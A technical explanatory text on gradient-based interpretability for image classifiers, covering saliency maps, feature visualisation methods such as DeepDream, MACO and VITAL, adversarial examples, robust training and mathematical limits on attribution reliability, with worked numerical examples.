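| 1 | (0.7, 1.2, 0.1) | (2, 2.4, −1) | 2.74 |
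| 2 | (0.9, 1.44, 0) | (2, 2.88, −1) | 3.87 |

Every step adds 0.2 to the first pixel and multiplies the second by 1.2. The two had equal derivatives at the start, but after 20 steps the first pixel is 4.5 and the second about 38. The score has no maximum, so the second pixel grows without limit. If it had started at exactly 0, its derivative would have been 0 and it would never have changed.

With a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ the objective becomes

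$$2x_1 - 2x_1^2 \;-\; x_2^2 \;-\; x_3 - 2x_3^2,$$

which peaks at $(0.5, 0, -0.25)$. The second pixel has gone, although the gradient at the original image ranked it joint first. The score at this "optimal" image is only 1.25, lower than the 1.8 at the start. A weaker penalty doesn't find a compromise, because for any $\lambda$ below 1 the second pixel still runs away. The final picture therefore depends on the regulariser as well as on the network, which is a problem for real images too.

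### What to maximise

The loop works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. *Feature Visualization* lists five common targets. In the table, $a_{x,y,z}$ is the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x, y)$ in the chosen layer.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the picture is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron (one unit) | $a_{x,y,z}$ | The pattern a filter responds to at one place |
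| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}$ | The same pattern anywhere in the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,z} a_{x,y,z}^2$ | Whatever the layer responds to most |
| Class score | $S_c$ | Evidence for a class |
| Class probability | $P_c$ | Evidence for a class and against its rivals |

Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective. The paper reports, as Simonyan and colleagues did, that optimising class scores gives better pictures than optimising probabilities. It suggests that this may be because softmax is harder to optimise through, rather than because lowering rival classes' scores also raises the probability. Probabilities are a sensible target if a strong generative model keeps the image realistic.

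A target can also be a combination of units. Adding a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations also often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single units did. More recent work gets its combinations from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) maximises such features in an image classifier, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same in a network for cell images. The cell study adds a penalty that favours dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its pictures is weak evidence about the network.

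Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google produced the best-known class picture in *Inceptionism*, where the images they generated for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training pictures might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is a good use of the method, because it revealed a possible problem without anyone having to suspect it first. The images don't establish how much the network depends on the arm, which would have to be tested on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

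### DeepDream

DeepDream usually starts from a photograph, and the user chooses a layer instead of a class. Mordvintsev and colleagues described a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one, the network then responds more strongly to the bird, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

This behaviour follows from the objective. Number the activations in the layer $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and take half the sum of their squares:

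$$L = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j a_j^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_j \, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each unit pushes the pixels in the direction that would increase its activation, with a weight equal to its current activation. A unit that responds strongly to the cloud's "wing" therefore has more weight than a weakly active unit, and a unit with zero activation has no effect.

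*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook with Google's original code, implements this in one line, which sets the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the layer's activations. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of that norm points in the same direction as the gradient in the code, and their difference in length has no effect because the program rescales every step.

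Suppose a layer has two units that copy two pixels, with activations of 1 and 0.2. Ten steps of size 0.1 on $L$, without rescaling, multiply both activations by about 2.6, to 2.59 and 0.52, so the gap between them grows from 0.8 to 2.07. The *DeepDream* tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, maximises the mean activation instead, which gives every active unit equal weight in the gradient. The same ten steps then raise both activations by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.7, and the gap stays at 0.8. Both programs are called DeepDream, but only the squared version gives stronger features more weight.

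The choice of layer determines which features appear in the image. Early layers produce strokes and ornamental patterns, and later ones produce eyes, faces or whole animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on animal pictures, so clouds turned into animals. The result also depends on the starting photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers, and leaves turned into birds and insects.

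Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code two weeks later, in a second post called *DeepDream* (2015). Before each ascent step, the notebook's program shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in a random direction, and it shifts the image back afterwards. It scales each step so that the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, change by 1.5 on average. It works at four sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. After ten steps at the smallest size, it enlarges the details it has added, puts them on the next larger copy of the photograph and continues. Using several sizes addresses a problem seen in TensorFlow's tutorial, where a run at a single size gave a noisy picture whose patterns all had the same scale.

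Google's notebook also enlarges the output by about 5% and feeds it back in, repeating this a hundred times. The original photograph soon becomes irrelevant, and random noise works equally well as a starting image. Some patterns keep returning whatever the starting image, which the notebook compares to basins of attraction. To get other patterns, the user can supply a second picture as a guide, such as a photograph of flowers. The program then increases the match between the image's activations and the most similar activations from the guide.

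### Why plain ascent gives noise

With no regulariser, the loop almost always ends in coloured static that the network responds to very strongly. *Feature Visualization* reports that careful tuning of the step size doesn't help. A long run brings out some of what the unit detects in real photographs, but the static still dominates.

Plain ascent can raise the score through thousands of tiny changes without drawing an object, partly because an image has so many pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the score's derivative for each value has a size of only 0.001, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by about 1.5. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is barely visible. Adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to change the label, exploit the same sensitivity.

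That explains why invisible changes are enough, but not why they look like static, with sharp differences from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to the architecture. Pooling, and convolutions whose filters skip positions, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, and the loop adds these patterns to the image at every step. The paper says this effect is not fully understood. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks also learn to use fine texture that helps with classification but that people cannot recognise. If so, some of the static does show what the unit responds to, in a form people can't read.

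### Penalties, transformations and learned priors

The squared-norm penalty does little to reduce static. For example, the pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both have a squared norm of 2. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second, so penalising it discourages static. *SALVE* subtracts both penalties from the activation. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect to a total variation penalty, but both methods also weaken real edges, which are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by smoothing the image while sparing strong edges.

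The program can also randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these transformations can build up. Static that depends on the exact position of each pixel tends to cancel out. *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a measure to reduce high frequencies (rapid changes from pixel to pixel).

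Fourier parameterisation changes the variables of the optimisation. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and the program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Let the image contain $wz$ of a certain wave, where $z$ is the variable and $w$ a fixed scale. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the wave itself, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $wg$. An ascent step changes $z$ by $\eta w g$ and the image by

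$$\Delta(wz) = \eta w^2 g.$$

With the same gradient, the amplitude of a broad wave with $w = 10$ therefore changes 100 times as fast as that of a fine wave with $w = 1$. Natural images have most of their energy in broad waves, so the method sets the scales to match. It also separates the colour channels, which rise and fall together in photographs.

The change of variables is not strictly a penalty, because it leaves the peaks of the objective where they were. It may still determine which peak the program reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regulariser. The paper's images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that it only speeds up the ascent, but static also decreased when all other regularisers were off.

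They ran 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar procedure with 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four models produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug". The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, and the smallest convolutional network repeated the insect many times.

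The most realistic pictures come from learned priors, where the program optimises the input of an image generator so that every candidate looks more or less like a photograph. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the resulting picture activates chosen units in a classifier. However, a realistic detail may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If Stable Diffusion usually draws dumbbells with arms, a picture of an arm and a dumbbell is not evidence about the classifier.

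### More than one picture per unit

Even a well-regularised picture can mislead if it shows only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a GoogLeNet unit whose picture contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Optimising several images at once with an added diversity term produced some with no eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

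The diversity term compares the images by their textures. For image $a$, the matrix $G_a$ records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$(G_a)_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\, a_{x,y,j}, \qquad C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b).$$

Maximising $C$ along with the activation makes the images differ more from one another. The same technique exposed the unit that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. But maximising $C$ can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't divide the images into natural categories. For a unit that responded to balls, separate images of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls would have been more useful. The varied images are therefore best treated as hypotheses to check against photographs, as the researchers did with the fur.

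### Deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked on GoogLeNet but often fails on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, then averaged the strengths of the waves in the resulting images. Fine waves were far stronger than in real photographs, a problem they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. Boosting the broad waves evidently no longer limited the fine ones enough.

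Their method, MACO, removes the program's control over those strengths. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at the average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ S\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big].$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ is a random transformation and $S$ is the target. People recognise objects mainly by phase, which determines where edges fall, so the optimisation can still form recognisable objects under the constraint. MACO needs only 256 steps and two transformations, random crops and added noise. It also averages the pixel gradients from all the steps into a mask that hides the parts of the image that the optimisation changed little.

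Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers, which recognised MACO's more easily than the Fourier method's in all 18 combinations of source network and classifier. When they removed the crops and noise from MACO, the average class score on a vision transformer rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like photographs by both of their measures. They also concede that a picture may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature, and MACO's constraint limits such departures.

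*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in real images instead of maximising an activation. The reference images come either from the class or from the patches that most activate a unit. The program records how their activations are distributed within each channel, then alters the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0, 4, 1 in the generated image and 0, 5, 0, 1 in the reference. The program assigns the reference values by rank, so the highest value, 4, gets the target 5, the next highest, 3, gets the target 1, and the other two get 0. The mean squared difference is $(4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5$, and gradient steps on the pixels reduce it. This loss penalises repetition, because an image tiled with dog faces has too many high values in some channels compared with the reference.

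For units inside the network, VITAL also uses an attribution method to weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks would include the grass behind many birds.

CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigned the right class to 67% of VITAL's pictures from a ResNet50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. This shows that VITAL's pictures are recognisable, but the method has an advantage because it copies activation statistics from real images of the class. Its basic loss for a class doesn't include the class score. A feature in the picture may therefore be typical of the photographs without being important to the classifier.

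The comparison also depends heavily on settings. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made for a ResNet. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, a ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures optimised for it. The teams used different versions of the network, and Fel's team used 512-pixel pictures while Görgün's used 224-pixel ones.

### From the best image to a range of images

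Feature visualisation searches for an image that maximises a model's response, so the result can produce a much stronger response than any natural image. Two recent studies applied it to models that predict brain activity from pictures. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a brain region that responds to faces, and the predicted response was about four times that to a photograph of a face. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), optimised images reached predicted responses 6.5 to 10.3 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the region, while the best of 1,492 natural images reached about 2.5. Such images show which visual features increase the predicted response, but nobody has tested whether the models' predictions are accurate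 at these extremes.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the problem to the objective. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation and $R$ the regulariser, is the same as finding the most probable image under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{-\lambda R(x)} \, e^{s(x)}.$$

The regulariser thus acts as an implicit assumption about what images look like. Using the squared norm corresponds to assuming that pixel values are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, which describes static better than photographs. The most probable image can also be very untypical. Under that bell curve it is all zeros, but a random draw of 150,528 values lies about 388 standard deviations away from it.

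Their alternative is to draw many images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference for high activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Say that 90% of images have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2, and that $\beta$ makes each extra unit of activation count tenfold. The weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so the draws come from the three groups in shares of 32%, 32% and 36%. Maximisation would only ever return the last group.

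In practice, EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, in place of $p$. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation and nudges the image along it. On 100 random features of the vision model DINOv3, with activations at similar levels, it scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO. Raters also found its pictures clearer, but only four of the raters were human. Neither comparison tested whether the pictures represent the features correctly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and needs more memory, and that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the vision model responds to.

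One experiment shows how much a second influence can affect the pictures. The generator was guided by both a feature's activation and the match with a fixed text prompt. Raising the prompt's weight increased the match score from 4 to 41 and completely changed the content of the pictures, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18.

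## What the two procedures share and where they part

For a photograph $I_0$ and a class score $S_c$, the basic saliency map $M$ and the image $I_1$ after one plain step of gradient ascent both come from the same input gradient $g$:

$$g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M = |g|, \qquad I_1 = I_0 + \eta\, g.$$

The map can therefore be recovered from the altered image. In the three-pixel example, one step of size 0.1 changed the image from (0.5, 1, 0.2) to (0.7, 1.2, 0.1). Dividing the changes (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) by the step size and dropping the signs gives the saliency map, (2, 2, 1). The altered image can't be recovered from the map, because the map doesn't record whether a pixel should become brighter or darker.

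The saliency method stops there and leaves the pixels alone. Gradient ascent computes a new gradient at the altered image, and after $n$ steps the total change is

$$I_n - I_0 = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} g(I_t).$$

When gradient ascent starts from a photograph, only the first gradient it adds describes the original image. Later gradients describe images already altered to raise the score. Integrated Gradients also adds up gradients over many images, but those images lie on a fixed line that ends at the photograph, and the result divides the photograph's own score among its pixels.

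Gradient ascent uses the signs of the derivatives, which the saliency map discards. A derivative's sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this differs from whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a pixel has the value −1, because it is darker than average, and a weight of +2. Its derivative is +2, so brightening it would raise the score, but it currently lowers the score by 2. To measure evidence, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced small patches with plausible alternatives and recorded how the odds of the class changed. For GoogLeNet and a photograph of a tabby cat, one ear counted strongly for "tabby cat" and large parts of the face counted against it.

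The saliency map matches the first step of optimisation exactly only if both also use the same target and the optimisation has no regulariser. Random shifts change the gradient, and a Fourier parameterisation rescales it. DeepDream starts from a photograph but usually targets a whole layer, so its first step strengthens whatever that layer already responds to, including features irrelevant to the label.

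| | Saliency map | DeepDream from a photograph | Class visualisation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which pixels of this photograph affect the class score most? | What does this layer already detect in this photograph? | What kind of image scores highly for this class? |
| Start image | The photograph | The photograph | Random noise |
| Target | A class score | All activations in a layer, usually squared | A class score |
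| Gradient evaluations | 1 | 40 in one run of Google's notebook (10 at each of 4 sizes) | Usually hundreds or thousands |
| What the program changes | Nothing | The pixels | The pixels, or the waves that make up the image |
| Output | One value per pixel | An altered photograph | A new image |
| Regulariser | Not needed | Random shifts and several image sizes improve the result | Needed for ordinary classifiers |

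### Where and what

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) illustrates the practical difference with a photograph of an iguana that raises several class scores in GoogLeNet. A saliency map for each class marks the region that matters, but doesn't show whether the network responds to the scales, the colour or the outline there. Feature visualisation produces a typical image for each class, but it is hard to tell which part of that image corresponds to something in the iguana. The saliency map has the advantage of describing a real input, since the optimised image may not resemble anything the network will ever receive.

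### The same gradient in adversarial examples

An attacker who wants to change a photograph's label without visible damage uses the input gradient too. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. For small changes $\delta$, the score of the attacker's chosen class rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. This sum is largest if every value moves by the full amount in the direction of its derivative's sign:

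$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i), \qquad \Delta S_c \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

The sum on the right is over the values of the saliency map before the program reduces the three colours to one. With the gradient (2, 2, −1) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the attack gains about 0.05. Faint values also count towards the sum, so the dark areas of a saliency map are not necessarily safe from an attacker.

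Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take several steps. After each step, the program brings any pixel that has changed by more than the limit back within it, then recomputes the gradient. Feature visualisation uses the same loop, but with a regulariser instead of a limit on the distance from the photograph.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran the loop without a photograph or a natural-image regulariser. They started from random pixels and raised the log-probability of a class until the classifier's confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary classifier, the results still looked like noise. They then asked how many independent directions these images varied in, using the participation ratio

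$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 3. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values, the ratio was about 3,060 for the optimised images of one class and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set of images that extends in nearly every direction comes close to any given image, so a small change can move that image into the set. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional sets, and starting noise had to move further to reach them. But the dimension and the distance aren't independent measurements. If a tiny change is enough to get a confident classification, the finished image is still mostly starting noise,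 and noise varies in every direction. The correlation fits their explanation but doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness.

### Why one gradient looks noisy and an optimised image can become legible

Part of the noise in a saliency map comes from what the gradient measures. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, observe that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its map cannot change with the object's position. A deep network's gradient does depend on the image, but they argue that this only reduces the problem, which could explain strong responses in apparently empty areas.

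The network may also actually use many faint cues. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Many others are almost pure noise, each shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 of these noisy features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

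The classifier's saliency map would be spread evenly over 10,000 weak features and show nothing at the strong one. It would look useless even though it was entirely faithful to the classifier. The classifier is also fragile, because moving each weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction reduces its accuracy to about 0.1%. The same change cannot flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. Photographs are far more complicated, but the example shows why a noisy map is not necessarily faulty.

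Gradient ascent can bring out a pattern that is invisible in any one gradient. Suppose the derivative at a pixel has a constant part of 0.1 and a random part that is +1 or −1 at each step. In a single gradient, the random part is ten times as large as the constant part. Over 2,500 steps, the constant part adds up to 250, while the random parts largely cancel and typically leave about 50. SmoothGrad relies on the same cancellation. Ascent also has a feedback loop, as in DeepDream, that can reinforce a pattern once it has begun to form.

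Accumulation alone isn't enough to produce a legible picture, because some of the static is also consistent from step to step and builds up unless a regulariser suppresses it. A legible picture therefore doesn't show that the network relies only on legible features, because the procedure may have filtered out the others.

### Classifiers whose gradients resemble the object

Some classifiers give recognisable gradients without any filtering. Adversarial training produces them by minimising the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the worst small change to each training image:

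$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

Adversarial training first searches for a harmful change $\delta$ to an image, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network labels the changed image correctly. Tsipras and colleagues compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. When attacks made much larger changes than the training had covered, an ordinary network's adversarial images looked like noisy copies of the original, while an adversarially trained network's often looked like members of another class.

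Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They drew a start image from a normal distribution fitted to the training images of a class, then followed the gradient towards that class while staying within a set distance of the start image. The results were recognisable without the usual regularisers, although the start image supplied typical colours and layout. The ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate.

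The pictures scored higher than those of BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, on the Inception Score (259 to 233), but much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because pictures score well on the Inception Score when another classifier labels them confidently, and theirs are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer between classifiers. Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the object itself. When they tried to turn horses into zebras with one type of robust classifier, they found that the classifier relied on backgrounds.

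Early evidence that robust networks see more like people do came mostly from inspecting images by eye, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured part of the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They correlated the logarithm of each pixel's saliency with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary vision transformer, whose saliency was higher in flat areas, and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. Loss gradients were also about a hundred times smaller in robust transformers, as expected if small changes to the pixels have little effect.

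These correlations also count edges in the background, so they don't show that the maps pick out the object. But the edges seem to matter to robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its class gradients with image edges, without showing it any adversarial examples or penalising the gradient's size. Under attack, the network classified 35% of images correctly, compared with 56% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, pushing the gradient onto the garment changed the maps much more than it changed the network's reliance on the coloured square.

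Tsipras and colleagues attribute object-like gradients to the features a network learns. An attacker can reverse the faint cues, so robust training makes them useless and leaves the network with the strong ones. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Training data show how the score should change along this surface but provide almost no information about directions that lead off it.

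Imagine images of two pixels that are always equal in nature, and compare two classifiers:

$$S = 5x_1 - 3x_2, \qquad S' = x_1 + x_2.$$

$S$ and $S'$ both give $2x$ for a natural image $(x, x)$, so they agree on every natural image. The gradient of $S$ is $(5, -3)$ and that of $S'$ is $(1, 1)$. The gradient of $S$ is the sum of $(1, 1)$, which points along the surface of natural images, and $(4, -4)$, which points off it. The second part accounts for 94% of the gradient's squared length. Changing the pixels by $(0.1, -0.1)$ raises $S$ by 0.8 and leaves $S'$ unchanged. A penalty on the size of the gradient favours $S'$, because its gradient lacks the off-surface part, which has no effect on the scores of natural images.

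Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the share of a model's squared gradient that points off the surface equals the share of its squared response that comes from off-surface noise. They also prove that the best possible classifier has gradients only in the parts of the image that carry information about the label. Whether robust training brings a real network close to this ideal is an empirical question.

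Srinivas and colleagues tested this by comparing the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which approximate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. The similarity increased with moderate robust training and then declined. Very strong robust training made networks insensitive even to natural changes, and accuracy fell sharply. So more robustness doesn't always give a more recognisable gradient. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training acts mainly on the off-surface part, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

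Even with robust training, unaided ascent often fails to produce a recognisable image. In the 2026 experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, images optimised from noise were recognisable for only a few classes of the most robust networks. A network that classified 71% of images correctly under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but most of its other results still looked like noise. Santurkar and colleagues' pictures may be better partly because of the images they started from.

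Adversarial training produces a different classifier, often a less accurate one, and the new saliency map explains that classifier rather than the original. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on one set of small photographs from 90.9% to 80.5%. Saliency was concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when they added noise to the input. However, the maps became less stable relative to changes in the network's output, so they could differ even when the class scores had hardly changed.

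### Methods that combine the two

Fong and Vedaldi use optimisation to make a saliency map. Their program leaves the network and the photograph fixed and adjusts a mask $m$, which has a value from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep) at each position. To find the smallest deletion that destroys the classification, it solves

$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ blurs the photograph $x_0$ wherever the mask is low, $f_c$ is the class probability, and the first term limits the deleted area. The optimisation takes 300 gradient steps. If deletion meant multiplying the pixels by the mask, the derivative of $f_c$ with respect to the mask would be gradient times input before anything was deleted. Mask optimisation continues from there and can reveal that two regions matter only together.

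The mask's starting point matters because of saturation. In the earlier two-pixel example, a mask that started with no deletion would have a zero gradient and never change. Fong and Vedaldi therefore start with a mask that deletes a central disc large enough to suppress 99% of the score.

Fong and Vedaldi's early masks had the same problem as unregularised feature visualisation. One drew swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Both made the network fail without showing what it had used. The remedies were similar to those used in feature visualisation: a total variation penalty, random shifts, and a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values that the program enlarges.

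Unlike a gradient map, a learned mask can be checked directly by deleting the region it highlights. In one photograph of a truck, another saliency method had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it considerably. The mask still depends on $\lambda$, which weighs its size against the loss of probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to choose $\lambda$ by fixing the area in advance and searching for the mask of that size with the greatest effect.

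Feature accentuation goes the other way and gives optimisation a particular photograph to explain. The program starts from the photograph and strengthens a chosen feature, as DeepDream does, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original:

$$\max_x \; f_v(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\rVert.$$

$f_v$ is the feature's activation, $f_\ell$ the activations in an early layer, and $\tau$ a random transformation applied to both images. If the picture is constrained too weakly, it fills with DeepDream-like hallucinations. Constraining its pixels produces faint patterns that resemble an adversarial attack. Comparing early-layer activations worked better, and the optimisation then exaggerated details already in the photograph.

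Optimising a photograph can also add features that the network did not find in the original. In *Feature Accentuation*, a photograph of an iguana gained bus-like features when it was optimised for "school bus", one of the classes whose scores the photograph suppressed most. The paper proposes using a saliency map as an opacity mask, so that changes show only where the original photograph supported the feature. The method scales the map against values from many photographs, because the usual practice of scaling each map to its own maximum would show even negligible evidence at full strength. An unreliable saliency map would still make the finished picture unreliable.

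Saliency can also steer the generation of a class image. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) noticed that gradient ascent often raises the class score by repeating the object. Their image for "Madagascar cat" had two cats after 100 steps and four after 500. They gave pixels with large accumulated gradients a higher learning rate, which took almost no extra computation because gradient ascent already computes those gradients. They then restarted from the most active area and let the image grow outwards from it, which usually left a single object.

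*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, keeps the methods separate but combines their outputs in one display. The display can show the most active channels at a position in a photograph as feature visualisations, so that a reader sees a picture of a floppy ear rather than a channel number. Attribution then estimates how much each channel raised or lowered a class score. The display can mislead readers if a visualisation suggests the wrong meaning for a channel or if attribution misjudges the channel's effect on the score.

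## Mathematical results on the reliability of both methods

Most proofs about the reliability of saliency maps and feature visualisation compare two networks that classify every image identically but get different explanations, or that get the same explanation but behave differently. Such a proof shows that a certain question cannot be answered from the explanation alone. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such networks, so most of the papers add experiments.

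### One function added to every score

A basic saliency map differentiates a raw class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the scores can change without any effect on the classification. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score. The factor $\exp g$ then cancels in the softmax:

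$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input image to every class score $S_c$ before the softmax leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged for every image. The saliency map changes, because the gradient of each score becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$.

Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images into two classes, with scores $S_1 = 2x_1$ and $S_2 = x_2$. At the image $(1, 1)$, the scores are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding $g = 10x_2$ to both scores changes them to 12 and 11 but leaves the probabilities the same. However, the gradient of the first score changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 10)$, so the second pixel in the saliency map goes from black to five times as bright as the first.

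The argument applies to any network that ends in a softmax and is large enough to compute $g$ as well, and to any method that starts from a single score, including Integrated Gradients. Someone with access to a network can therefore alter it so that its maps mislead while its predictions stay the same, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates on VGG19. The argument doesn't show that ordinary training adds a misleading $g$.

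One remedy is to differentiate the difference between two scores, since $g$ cancels in $S_1 - S_2$. In the example, this gives $(2, -1)$ both before and after the change. Another is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k.$$

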